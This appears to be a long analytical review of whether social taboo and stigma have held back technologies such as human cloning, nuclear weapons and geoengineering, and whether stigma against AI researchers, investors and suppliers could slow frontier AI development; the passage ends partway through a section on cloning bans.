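# Social taboo and stigma as a restraint on building a technology: human cloning, chemical weapons, eugenics and frontier AI

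## What a taboo on a technology is, and how to tell whether it worked

A taboo is a prohibition that people hold to without weighing the pros and cons, and whose breach provokes disgust or outrage. Familiar taboos concern food, sex and the dead, but people also speak of taboos on technologies, such as poison gas, human cloning and the first use of a nuclear bomb. When such a technology stays unbuilt or unused, people often attribute this to moral disgust, but danger, expense, law or lack of interest could usually explain it too. The main difficulty in studying these taboos is telling which of these explanations is right.

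Human cloning illustrates the difficulty. In 1996 scientists at the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh cloned a sheep, Dolly, from the cell of an adult animal. Two years later the physicist Richard Seed announced that he would clone a person before any legislature could forbid it. "Cloning is inevitable," he wrote in WIRED magazine. "If I don't do it, someone else will." Dave Karpf reviewed the magazine's archive in 2024 and found that it made the same case from 1997 to 2002. Its February 2001 cover promised a human clone within twelve months. Science Musings' *Cloning humans* (1998), a column by a writer who was not an enthusiast and had no settled view of the ethics, also predicted that human cloning would happen and that hardly anyone could do anything to stop it. More than 25 years later, nobody has shown that a cloned child exists.

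### Norms, taboos, stigma and law

A norm is a shared expectation about how members of a group ought to behave. Jurkovich (2019), in *What Isn't a Norm?*, divides this into an actor, an action and a sense of obligation, all of which a society must hold in common. Without a sense of obligation, a common behavior is only a habit. Many Americans drink coffee in the morning, for example, but nobody shames those who don't. An expectation that doesn't specify an actor is only a moral principle. Everyone may agree that no one should have to sleep on the street, but if the principle doesn't specify who must provide housing, nobody in particular has done wrong when someone sleeps there. Jurkovich therefore looks for evidence of a norm in how people respond to violations. If a violator faces no social penalty, there was no norm, however much people praise the good behavior.

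A taboo is an especially strong norm. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) traces how the first use of nuclear weapons became close to unthinkable in American policy. It calls this a taboo because the prohibition concerns a danger, people expect awful or uncertain consequences from breaking it, and there is a bright line, so that a small bomb on a battlefield would break it just as a large one on a city would. Officials also eventually stopped arguing about the prohibition and took it for granted. The idea of a danger that spreads has its roots in anthropology. Mary Douglas argued that people call a thing dirty when it does not fit their categories, and that a broken taboo threatens the whole community and not just the offender. An article in E-International Relations applies her *Purity and Danger* (1966) to nuclear weapons. A clone, who would be both child and genetic twin of the same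 person, is a fairly good example of something that does not fit people's categories.

Stigma is a mark of disgrace on a person, firm or activity that leads others to shun it. A taboo forbids an act, whereas a stigma attaches to whoever or whatever people connect with the act. *The Affect Heuristic* (2001), a chapter on how people respond to risk, extends the word from people to technologies, places and products. It adds that people shun a stigmatized thing not only because they believe it is hazardous, but also because it has spoiled something that was, or should have been, good. Taboo and stigma often occur together, but cigarette makers carry a stigma even though smoking is not taboo.

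A law also differs from a norm, because it can be in force when hardly anyone believes in it. Jurkovich recalls that nobody in her college dormitory lost standing for streaming films illegally. She also gives the more serious example of torture. The United States has ratified the convention against it, yet 63 percent of Americans said in a 2016 Reuters poll that torture was often or sometimes justified. The norm against using nuclear weapons, by contrast, developed without a legal ban. When Tannenwald wrote, no treaty explicitly prohibited their use, as one did for chemical weapons, and the nuclear powers consistently voted against United Nations resolutions that declared it illegal.

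A taboo is harder to distinguish from a judgment that something is too risky, because the same people usually voice both. President Clinton, as Time reported, called Seed's plan "untested and unsafe and morally unacceptable." Enough successful animal trials could in principle answer the complaints about testing and safety, but not the moral one. Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, find a similar split among moral objections to nuclear weapons. Some people hold to a taboo, seeing the weapons as horrific in themselves, while others object because the weapons kill civilians on a vast scale. Both groups would condemn the bombing of a city, but only the second could accept a small, accurately guided warhead aimed at a target far from any town.

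### Research, building, possession and use

A taboo can restrain people from researching, building, possessing or using a technology, and restraint at one of these stages is weak evidence of restraint at the others. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. Tannenwald contrasts the nuclear taboo with the Hindu taboo on eating beef, because governments may own nuclear weapons and openly prepare to use them. At the height of the arms race in the 1980s, the world's arsenals held nearly 70,000 warheads, though leaders had largely stopped talking of using them.

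The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of biological weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also bans developing, producing and stockpiling them. No country openly runs a biological weapons program, but the Soviet Union kept developing the weapons after signing the convention. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an otherwise hopeful survey of bans, acknowledges this. It was published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop and how societies have handled other powerful technologies. A taboo on building a weapon is probably broken more often than a taboo on using it, because an attack has witnesses, while a laboratory may have none outside its own staff.

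Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by dispersing particles in the upper atmosphere, was taboo even at the research stage. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, credits the climate scientist Paul Crutzen with breaking the taboo by publishing on the subject in 2006. Within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold, though opposition to outdoor experiments continued. Worsening climate forecasts might have revived the topic anyway, but the speed of the change suggests that a research taboo can depend on a small community and break when one eminent member ignores it.

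The four points affect one another. Korzekwa observes that nuclear plants at first got cheaper as countries built more of them, with each doubling of capacity cutting the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction. Around 1970 costs began to rise instead, steeply in the United States and gently in France. Korzekwa's explanation is that regulation and public opposition reduced the number of plants built, so engineers learned less about building them cheaply and safely. If that is right, people who object only to the use of a technology may end up slowing its development too.

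### The claim that technology is inevitable

Seed's argument applies to far more than cloning. If a technology is feasible and somebody stands to gain from it, anyone who abstains leaves the gain to a less scrupulous rival, and the technology gets built anyway. Andy Grove of Intel made the same claim about technology in general in 1998. Soldiers and scientists had made it about nuclear weapons decades earlier. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could get hold of them, and the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said in 1960 that some were certain to go off within ten years.

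The usual reply is to point to technologies that were feasible and that someone had reason to want, but that nobody built or nobody used. Matthijs Maas collects many in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Governments considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on radiological "death dust", and nobody built the bomb Edward Teller designed to be 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Maas has a longer working list of about 160 candidates, many of which still need proper investigation. He suspects that even this is an undercount, because people forget the weapons that armies didn't build. But such a list can also make restraint look more common than it is, because someone who looks for cases will find them, and the list leaves out the tempting technologies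 that went ahead. *Muddling Along* concedes that most technologies face neither a ban nor stifling regulation.

One clear case of restraint refutes the claim that whatever can be done will be done, but showing that a taboo was responsible takes much more evidence. Maas finds that governments dropped projects because of cost, bureaucratic infighting, diplomatic bargaining or doubts that the technology would work, and sees real moral or normative concern in only a few cases. Some of his examples may have simpler explanations than the ones he gives. He attributes the decline of the early electric car to a feeling that petrol cars were more masculine and better suited to touring, but the poor batteries of the time may be enough to explain it. Karpf rejects claims of inevitability, which he regards as a way of moving an argument from "if" to "when", yet disgust plays little part in his account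 of why nobody cloned a child. He points to the cost of basic research, the 277 attempts it took to produce Dolly, and the certainty that a university would fire the whole team.

### AI Impacts' collection of resisted temptations

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* is the most direct attempt to isolate the right kind of restraint. It covers cases in which an actor might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not fall directly on that actor. This excludes ordinary prudence, such as a company dropping a product likely to burn down its own factory. But it includes more than taboos, because an actor could also hold back out of calm worry about risks to strangers.

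Jeffrey Heninger investigated three cases for the project. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* reports the results, with estimates of value that span a factor of ten.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | AI Impacts' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments that would have to come first |
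| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, accidents alarmed the public, and politicians acted |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives, for COVID-19 | Ethics boards have more to fear from approving a harmful trial than from blocking a useful one |

A longer list contains plausible cases that AI Impacts had not investigated when the page was last updated in October 2023. It includes human genetic engineering and chemical weapons, along with airships, fracking, nanotechnology and the use of nuclear explosions in construction.

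Korzekwa's main conclusion from the three studies is that social attitudes toward a technology and its regulation strongly influence whether anyone pursues it. He guesses that if Pfizer had defied regulators and medical ethics by infecting volunteers to test its COVID-19 vaccine, it would have lost its standing among doctors and might not have survived, a heavier penalty than any fine. He warns that his text sounds more confident than he is. In the nuclear and medical cases, much of the shame attaches to breaking the rules, which is different from disgust at the technology. Building a reactor without a license would disgrace a power company, though building one with a license is perfectly respectable in France.

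Korzekwa's biggest doubt is whether the people who could have pursued these technologies were really tempted to. Society would have gained enormously from a vaccine two months sooner, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which utilities can't charge for. Developers who couldn't profit from a technology's benefits may have had little temptation to resist.

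### Four questions to ask of each case

These difficulties suggest a test for any claim that a taboo held a technology back.

- **Was the technology feasible?** If nobody could have made it work, its absence needs no moral explanation.
- **Did anyone with the means want it?** Seed wanted to clone a human being, but the Center for Genetics and Society pointed out at the time that he did not have the money.
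- **Did the stigma come before the law, or act apart from it?** People may obey a ban only because they fear prosecution. Stigma shows more clearly where they held back before the ban existed, or in places it did not reach.
- **Can rival explanations account for the restraint?** The usual rivals are weak demand, danger, law, deterrence and a better substitute.

Ruling out rival explanations is the hardest part, because the causes of something that did not happen leave little evidence. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald looks for cases where the main rival explanation, fear of nuclear retaliation, could not apply. That fear cannot easily explain why the United States held back in the years when it alone had the bomb, or in Vietnam, or against Iraq in 1991. She concludes that the taboo is a necessary part of the explanation but not all of it, and that norms make some choices less likely without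 ruling them out. Even in these cases, the taboo's effect is hard to separate from self-interest. Goddard and Larkin note that a government facing an enemy without nuclear weapons may still worry that the enemy's ally will retaliate, or that using the weapons will set a precedent others later follow.

An invented case shows how the questions work together. Suppose a company learns to grow meat from human muscle cells, taken painlessly from paid donors, but no shop ever sells any. A taboo may be the reason, but other explanations have to be ruled out. If a pilot plant produced edible batches, the product was feasible. If every diner would refuse to eat it, there was nothing to restrain. But suppose a restaurant chain had offered $20 million for exclusive rights, the company's suppliers stopped filling its orders in March, and parliament passed a ban in November. Then there was a willing buyer,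 and the ban cannot explain why the suppliers stopped in March. Perhaps they feared that human tissue would spread disease. If they kept selling to a firm that grew human skin for burn patients and ran much the same risk, disgust is the better explanation. If they dropped both customers, fear of disease is explanation enough. Even if the evidence points to disgust, stigma only stopped this company from serving this buyer. The lack of other customers explains most of the product's absence from shops.

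### Why people ask the question of AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building more capable ones. Superintelligence is AI that would far exceed human ability at nearly all mental tasks. Some people think very advanced AI could do catastrophic harm if its makers cannot control it, and so ask whether the world could hold off from building it. They often hear the same answer Seed gave. Karpf attributes a version of it to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in which people should root for his company because someone else will build human-level AI if it does not.

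The older cases apply only partly to AI. Korzekwa points out that the geoengineering taboo took hold in a small, young field, whereas many researchers have already committed their careers to AI, and that a data center training a powerful model may look much like one updating a search engine. He adds that opposition to nuclear power can achieve something by succeeding in Italy even if it fails in France, but a taboo on AI that held in most countries would not be enough if a single AI system could endanger everyone. Maas notes that past projects were easier to abandon when they promised no profitable products along the way, whereas AI does promise them. However, *Muddling Along* notes that at several stages of the AI supply chain only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work, so restraint would need the cooperation of fewer people.

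Korzekwa judged in 2023 that the public did not yet see building AI in defiance of regulation as villainous, as it would see building an unlicensed nuclear reactor. By Jurkovich's definition, even widespread dislike of AI is not a norm until people agree on who must not do what. They might agree, for example, that companies must not train models above a certain size, that investors must not fund companies that do, or that people must not work for them.

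## How stigma could stop people from building something

Even when people agree that nobody should build a technology, their disapproval can stop builders only if it holds up when builders offer money or benefits in return for tolerance. It also has to reach the people builders depend on, such as engineers, investors and suppliers, and lead so many of them to withdraw that the builders can't replace them. Researchers have studied these steps mostly one at a time, and in settings far from AI.

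### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, divide the life of an international norm into three stages. In the first, emergence, a few committed people, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade others that an accepted practice is wrong. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, was one. After his experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859, he helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders not to treat captured medical staff as spoils of war. Because a new norm has to displace an old one, its promoters often behave badly by the standards of the day, as suffragettes did when they broke windows and refused to pay taxes.

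If the entrepreneurs win over enough governments, the norm reaches a tipping point. In the second stage, the cascade, other governments adopt it quickly, even without pressure at home. By 1930, more than 80 years after the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848, twenty countries had adopted women's suffrage, about a third of those that then existed. Another 48 adopted it in the next twenty years. By May 1997, 60 governments supported a ban on land mines, again about a third, and by the end of that year 124 had signed the treaty. Finnemore and Sikkink think the latecomers want to look legitimate, to fit in and to think well of themselves. In the last stage, internalization, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

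Many norms never reach a tipping point. The temperance movement was powerful and shared many organizers with the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage, but it never reached one. One explanation is that norms spread best when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and the chain from cause to harm is short, or when they promise equal legal opportunity. By that standard, a chatbot that harms a child is a better subject for a campaign than a future system that might kill everyone. But Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody has a theory of why tipping happens or can predict when it will, so support from one-third of states is closer to a minimum for tipping than a trigger.

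A norm's success also depends on which countries join. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm can't achieve its purpose without that state. The United States refused to sign the land mine treaty, but the norm spread anyway because a ban still protects people in the places where it holds. A norm against building frontier AI would be more likely to fail without the United States, because the leading companies are there.

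Their evidence concerns governments rather than individuals, such as an engineer choosing an employer. But they point out that legal scholars had described a similar process within countries, which also involved entrepreneurs, imitation and cascades.

### Why some values resist trade-offs

Even someone who accepts a norm may drop it for a good enough offer. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) study values for which people claim that no offer is good enough. They define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so its members refuse to weigh it against ordinary goods. Members refuse partly because making the comparison is itself damaging, as when someone becomes less of a friend by working out what price they would take for a friend. The difficulty of comparing unlike things can't fully explain the refusal, since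 people make such comparisons whenever they choose between apples and oranges.

In one experiment, 228 people each read one of eight versions of a story about Robert, a hospital director. In four versions, he had $1 million and could either pay for a liver transplant for Johnny, who was five, or buy equipment and raise salaries. On a scale of 1 to 7, readers' outrage averaged 5.41 if he kept the money for the hospital and 2.45 if he saved Johnny. When he saved Johnny, outrage averaged 1.51 if he decided without hesitating and 3.43 if he decided after long thought. In the other four versions, Robert had to choose which of two dying children would get the only available liver, and readers thought better of him if he agonized over the decision.

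*Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people outraged by a taboo trade-off often go along with it once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. If people react to companies in the same way, an AI developer that carefully weighs a risk to human life against its revenue and publishes the result might anger them more than one that keeps quiet. The developer would do better to present the decision as weighing some lives against others, for example by arguing that delay will deprive patients of drugs AI could have discovered.

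There are other reasons to doubt that sacred values are as firm as people say. People can condemn Robert on a questionnaire without giving anything up, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that people may not act on the values their community proclaims. *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) notes that most of the research used low stakes, and argues that people have to defer less to sacred values as the stakes rise, because nobody can give unlimited resources to every sacred cause. Communities also differ in what they hold sacred. When Tetlock and colleagues asked politically active students about buying and selling organs, votes and adoption rights, the idea outraged liberals, conservatives and socialists but barely annoyed libertarians. AI researchers could be a similar exception, seeing nothing shameful in work that much of the public condemns.

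### How stigma reaches associates

Chip suppliers and banks do not build AI, so stigma against building it affects them only if it spreads. In *Tetlock and Taboo*, the economist Bryan Caplan quotes Tetlock's definition of a taboo in the original Polynesian sense, which includes a capacity for "contaminating anyone or anything associated with violations." Tetlock and colleagues tested something close to this by asking the same students about a student government official who would not oppose funding for a campus group. The group had invited a speaker who favored letting people sell adoption rights, so the official was several steps away from any sale. Students who felt more outrage at taboo trades also tended to judge the official more harshly, though the correlations were modest (0.29 to 0.36).

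A developer's associates can shun it without feeling disgust. A bank can think a client decent and still drop it if it expects other clients to object. This makes stigma look stronger than the private opinions behind it. It also makes stigma fragile, because the bank may take the client back once it notices that nobody complains.

### Miller's argument about AI

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller applied this kind of reasoning to AI in a 2023 essay for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. The question was how likely it was that by 2043 someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. Miller thought forecasters concentrated on the technical difficulty and assumed that talent and money would remain available. He argued that a moral backlash could cut off both, perhaps more effectively than strict regulation.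 In the essay he took no position on whether stigmatizing AI would be good, but he has since called for it.

He expected three main triggers. The first was unemployment, especially among lawyers, accountants, programmers and other professionals, who would have the education and free time to organize. He thought this would provoke a backlash within 5 to 20 years. The second was sex, including deepfake pornography, erotic chatbots that imitate real people, and robots that the public might come to see as slaves. The third was violence, such as hacked cars or assassination by drone. He also listed propaganda, gambling and harm to children as possible triggers. He thought two centuries of fiction, from *Frankenstein* to *The Terminator*, had already prepared the public to react.

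These triggers come from particular uses of AI, and most of them don't require AGI. For the backlash to slow AGI, people would have to hold the whole field responsible for its worst products. Miller expected them to, because moral disgust spreads by contagion. The backlash would then reach four chokepoints, which are resources that builders need and that stigma might cut off.

Stigma could stop people from building a technology by driving talented researchers out of the field. Miller imagined AI researchers becoming as disreputable as convicted sex offenders, with parents disowning them and landlords turning them away. Most could leave for well-paid work in computer games or cybersecurity, and he thought they were unusually likely to because they were used to admiration. By contrast, people who study the genetics of behavior or intelligence have faced hostility for decades and have become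 thick-skinned.

Funding would fall as investors added AI to the industries they screen out, along with tobacco and weapons. If a large company owned a stigmatized AI laboratory, its share price would fall until it sold or closed the laboratory. Suppliers would also withdraw, including chip makers, cloud providers, lawyers, caterers and office cleaners.

Law is the chokepoint that Miller supports with historical evidence. He argues that chemical weapons bans were fairly easy to agree on because the public was already horrified by mustard gas after the First World War, and that human cloning bans came easily because cloning had become morally stigmatized in the 1990s. The reverse happened with cannabis, which was legalized as the stigma faded. He also thinks stigma makes a ban enforceable without mass surveillance, because colleagues and relatives would report violators. If he is right about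 the order of events, stigma helped create the bans, but it is still unclear how much restraint came from the stigma and how much from the law that followed.

Whether stigma stops people from building something depends largely on how intense it is. If landlords refused to house AI researchers, few would stay in the field at any salary. Milder disapproval, like what tobacco executives face, lets people choose whether to stay.

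### When a person takes the job

A simple condition describes that choice. A person takes a job if

pay + prestige − cost of stigma > value of the best alternative

where everything is in dollars a year. The cost of stigma is the extra pay that would just make up for lost friendships, arguments at home and the like. The numbers below are invented for illustration. They describe an engineer whose best alternative is a job in cybersecurity worth $450,000 a year to her.

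| Situation | Pay | Prestige | Cost of stigma | Total | Takes the AI job? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stigma | $600,000 | $50,000 | $0 | $650,000 | Yes |
| Mild stigma | $600,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $550,000 | Yes |
| Strong stigma, no prestige left | $600,000 | $0 | $250,000 | $350,000 | No |
| Same strong stigma, higher pay | $750,000 | $0 | $250,000 | $500,000 | Yes |

Mild stigma makes the engineer less happy but doesn't change her choice, because the AI job was worth $200,000 more to her than the alternative. Strong stigma makes it worth $100,000 less than the alternative, so any raise above $100,000 brings her back. Giving 1,000 engineers like her the $150,000 raise in the last row would cost $150 million a year. A university department could not pay that, but a company that spends billions on computing might be able to.

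The condition assumes that money can make up for stigma, which is doubtful where a sacred value is involved. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes an experiment about Iran's nuclear program. Some participants read about a deal in which the United States would reduce its aid to Israel, and others read about a deal that also paid Iran $40 billion. Among those who held the program sacred, adding the money lowered support for the deal and increased anger. An engineer who thinks building superintelligence is monstrous may likewise find a bigger offer more insulting, in which case no amount of money would make up for the stigma. The condition is more plausible for people who mainly mind what others think.

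The terms also affect one another. Each colleague who leaves makes staying lonelier, which can lead others to leave, much like a cascade among governments. But if stigma also follows people after they stop working on AI, it makes their other options worse, which gives those still in the field a reason to stay.

### What finance research has measured

The cost of stigma is visible in a company's share price when investors shun it, but not on an engineer's payslip. If some investors refuse to own the company, the price has to fall until others are willing to buy. Those buyers then earn more on each dollar they invest, and the company raises less money from each share it sells. Economists call this a higher cost of capital.

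*The price of sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) looked for these traces in American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies. Institutions such as pension funds, banks and universities held about 23% of the shares, compared with 28% at similar companies in other industries. The shares returned 0.26 to 0.29 percentage points a month more than comparable ones, or somewhat over 3 percentage points a year. Their prices were 15–20% lower relative to measures such as earnings and book value. However, mutual funds and independent advisers (including hedge funds) did not avoid the shares to any significant degree. The paper also cites an earlier study of the shareholder boycott of apartheid South Africa, which found little discernible effect on the value of companies that operated there.

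Shunning isn't the only possible reason for the high returns. Tobacco stocks' returns may partly reflect the enormous lawsuits the companies faced, though the other sin stocks still returned an extra 21 basis points a month. *Sin Stocks Revisited* (Blitz and Fabozzi, 2017) attributes the returns to the companies' profitability and investment patterns, which predict high returns in other industries too. But *Shunned Stocks and Market States* (Han, Li and Onishchenko, 2021) found an advantage of 43 basis points a month over 1963–2018, which persisted from 2009 to 2018 even though traders who had read about it might have been expected to compete it away. *A Sustainable Capital Asset Pricing Model (S-CAPM)* (Zerbib, 2022) estimates the effect of exclusion at 2.79% a year.

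Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculate how much exclusion by itself should matter and get a far smaller number. Their result depends on how much money ethical investors control, how many companies they avoid, and how closely the shunned shares move with the rest of the market. Ethical investors hold less than 2% of US stock market wealth, and the shunned shares move so closely with the others that most people need little incentive to swap one for the other. Divestment therefore raises the cost of capital by 0.44 basis points. Berk told Stanford Graduate School of Business in *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies* that the effect was only 8 basis points even in an earlier version that used a trade group's much higher count of ethical investors. Ethical investors would have to make up more than 80% of the market to make a real difference.

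A return gap of 3% a year is about 700 times as large as 0.44 basis points. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since the return gap also reflects anything else unusual about sin companies. Norway's sovereign wealth fund publishes the names of the companies it excludes on ethical grounds, which offers a way to separate the effect of exclusion from those other traits. Berle, He and Ødegaard found in *The stock market and corporate consequences of ethical exclusions* (2025) that the excluded companies returned about 5% a year more than expected, and that the gap disappeared for those the fund later readmitted. Yet neither the fund's selling nor its announcements lowered share prices permanently, and only 14% of the exclusions ended because the company had changed its behavior. The fund may mostly be excluding companies that were risky anyway, or that many investors already avoided.

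Shivaram Rajgopal and two co-authors also doubt that being labelled a sin stock has much effect on a company. They found no difference in institutional ownership or valuation between sin companies and others after accounting for size, past performance and other basics, according to Columbia Business School's *Does Divesting Sin Stocks Really Hurt Targeted Companies*. The exception was new debt, which cost sin companies more. Rajgopal attributes this to the smaller size of debt markets, where a few investors with scruples can have more influence. This may matter for AI, because a young company that needs billions of dollars from a handful of backers is more exposed than one whose shares trade among millions of people. But even if the highest of these estimates is right, stigma would not stop a project with large expected profits. If a company that used to need an 8% return now needs 13%, it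 drops its marginal plans and keeps the ones its owners are excited about.

### Objections and replies

Pornography, tobacco and arms companies have carried a stigma for decades and are still in business. This is a problem for Miller, who mentions all three as industries that investors avoid. One reply is that frontier AI needs scarcer people and far more capital than a cigarette factory does, so it would take fewer refusals to hurt it. That reply works less well for arms makers, who also need skilled engineers and manage to hire them. Many of those engineers presumably believe they are defending their country, and AI companies can offer their staff the same belief. I think these industries are strong evidence against the claim that stigma ends an industry, but weaker evidence against the claim that it only makes an industry smaller or slower.

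A more worrying possibility is that stigma drives out mainly the people with scruples. Berk and van Binsbergen make this point about shareholders. People who sell on ethical grounds probably care more than the people who buy from them, so the company ends up with owners who are less likely to press for reform. In the invented example of the engineers, with pay at $600,000 and the prestige gone, suppose 1,000 people have the necessary skills, and the stigma costs 300 of them $250,000 a year but the other 700 only $50,000. A company that needs 600 engineers can fill every post without a raise, and loses only the people most likely to object to something reckless. If it needs 900, it has to win back 200 of the sensitive ones. Skilled people may be harder to replace than shareholders, but that answers the objection only when there are too few indifferent people to fill the posts. Miller's own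 example of intelligence researchers suggests that a stigmatized field can carry on with tougher people.

Stigma can also drive work into secrecy or abroad. Hong and Kacperczyk found that sin companies borrow more than similar firms, which they attribute partly to debt markets being less transparent than stock markets. Governments can hide entire programs, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. Frontier AI is harder to hide than a laboratory because it needs large data centers and many chips, and because researchers who work in secret lose the prestige of publishing. Miller would add that colleagues who disapprove may report secret work. That safeguard is missing in a country or company where nobody disapproves, and work is most likely to move to those places.

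Few people expected to get rich from cloning a child, but AI could bring profits, medical advances and military power. A company that expects large enough profits can pay people enough to overcome almost any stigma. One can answer that the feared harm is larger too, and that more money makes the offer worse for people who hold human survival sacred. I find this convincing for a minority, but most people seem more likely to defer less to sacred values as the stakes rise, particularly when the benefits include saving lives.

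Frontier AI shares its chips and methods with products that people accept. Finnemore and Sikkink report that clear and specific norms tend to work better, but a supplier often can't tell what customers will do with the chips it sells. If stigma spreads to everything that uses the technology, as Miller expected, people will have to give up useful products to shun it, and fewer will do so. Campaigners could instead set a limit on computing power. Suppliers could follow such a rule, but people would find it hard to feel disgust when a company exceeds a numerical limit. It may be easier to condemn an openly stated aim, such as building AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, although a company could then stop stating it.

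## Historical evidence: human reproductive cloning

Human reproductive cloning means producing a baby who is a genetic copy of another person, living or dead. Most people think this is wrong, and as far as anyone can tell, nobody has done it. Geoffrey Miller used it as an example of stigma leading easily to a ban. But the taboo could only hold people back once cloning a person was possible, which was much later than the headlines about Dolly suggested.

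### How nuclear transfer works

Scientists made Dolly by somatic cell nuclear transfer. A somatic cell is an ordinary body cell, such as a skin cell, not an egg or sperm. A scientist removes the nucleus, which contains nearly all the DNA, from an unfertilized egg, then puts a somatic cell from the animal to be copied next to the emptied egg. A pulse of electricity fuses the two and makes the egg start dividing. Weintraub explains in *Cloning's Long Legacy* that this works without sperm because the nucleus of a body cell has all the DNA an embryo needs, while an egg normally has only half.

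Within about a week, the embryo becomes a hollow ball of cells. In therapeutic cloning, researchers remove the inner cells, which destroys the embryo, and grow them into embryonic stem cells. These can become any tissue and should be compatible with the patient whose DNA they carry. In reproductive cloning, a doctor transfers the embryo to a uterus in the hope of a birth. The laboratory work is the same up to that point, so anyone who learns to do therapeutic cloning has also learned most of what reproductive cloning requires.

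Most cloned embryos die because the DNA of a body cell carries chemical marks suited to the cell's original function, and the egg has to reset them. *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared cloned monkey embryos with embryos made by injecting a sperm into an egg. The cloned embryos had too few of one common kind of mark (30.0% against 39.6%), and at least one gene was active in both parents' copies when only the father's should have been. Their placentas were overgrown and calcified. Losses of cloned fetuses peaked around day 40 of pregnancy, about 100 days earlier than in the comparison group.

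### When cloning a person became possible

*Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells* (1997) described Dolly, the only lamb to come from 277 nuclear transfers of adult cells. Scientific American's *A Clone in Sheep's Clothing* noted at the time that nobody could be sure the technique would work in another species. Samiec (2024), in *Molecular Mechanisms of Somatic Cell Cloning and Other Assisted Reproductive Technologies*, counts 25 mammal species cloned this way, though only 0.1% to 5% of the reconstructed eggs lead to offspring.

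Monkeys and humans were much harder to clone. Greely (2020), a Stanford law professor who follows the biosciences, recounts the attempts in *Human reproductive cloning*. For years the reconstructed eggs divided a few times and then died. In 2004 and 2005 the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk reported that he had cloned human embryos and grown stem cells from them, but his results were fraudulent. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon used more than 15,000 monkey eggs in its efforts and obtained stem cells from cloned monkey embryos in 2007. The team cloned human embryos in 2013, helped by caffeine in the culture medium, and repeated this with cells from adults a year later. Other laboratories soon did the same.

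In January 2018 a Chinese team reported the births of the first monkeys cloned from somatic cells. The table combines results from that experiment with those from *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer* (2019) and Liao and colleagues.

| Experiment | Surrogate mothers | Pregnancies | Live births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-tailed macaques, fetal cells, 2018 | 21 | 6 | 2, both healthy |
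| Long-tailed macaques, adult cells, 2018 | 42 | 22 | 2, both short-lived |
| Long-tailed macaques, cells of a gene-edited monkey, 2019 | 65 | 16 | About 5 |
| Rhesus macaques, standard method, 2024 | 96 | 22 | 1, died within a day |
| Rhesus macaques, new method, 2024 | 7 | 2 | 1, alive after two years |

Liao and colleagues put the inner cells of a cloned embryo into the outer shell of an ordinary one, so that the fetus would have a normal placenta. They started with 113 cloned embryos, transferred only 11, and produced one healthy monkey. One animal is too few to estimate a success rate, but the new method targets the placental defect that seems to kill most clones.

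In the 2019 experiment, researchers transferred 325 embryos cloned from a monkey that had already been born. If human cloning went as well, one baby would take about 65 embryos, 13 surrogate mothers and three pregnancies, two of which would fail. American clinics typically pay egg donors about $5,000 per donation, so if each donor supplied ten usable eggs, the eggs would cost around $35,000. A rich customer could easily afford that, and probably the surrogates too. Finding 13 women willing to take the risk would be harder, and ensuring that none of them told anyone would be harder still.

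Nobody knew how to clone a human embryo before 2013, which is enough to explain why there were no cloned children for the first 16 of the 29 years since Dolly was announced. A taboo could have made the difference only after 2013, and until 2018 anyone trying to clone a child would have had no reported primate birth from the method that produced Dolly to build on.

Stigma may have delayed the science. Dietrich Egli, a developmental biologist at Columbia University, told Weintraub that cloning research received very little funding, and even less when it involved human cells, but he blamed the popularity of newer technologies. The US National Institutes of Health did give more than three dozen grants for cloning-related research on monkeys and apes between 1991 and 2004. Work on embryos has continued. In South Korea, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2020) made human stem cells by nuclear transfer, as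 described in *Cryopreserved Human Oocytes and Cord Blood Cells*. Matoba, Kurotaki and colleagues (2025) did so with marmosets in *Derivation of embryonic stem cells from cloned blastocysts*. Scientists have been willing to clone human embryos but not to transfer them to a uterus.

### Bans, and a ban that failed

Condemnation of human cloning preceded the laws against it. News of Dolly, the cloned sheep, broke on February 23, 1997, and a member of Congress introduced a bill against human cloning within days. President Clinton barred federal funding for cloning human beings, and his bioethics commission concluded that the technique was not yet safe for people. Other governments moved quickly to ban human cloning before anyone had tried it.

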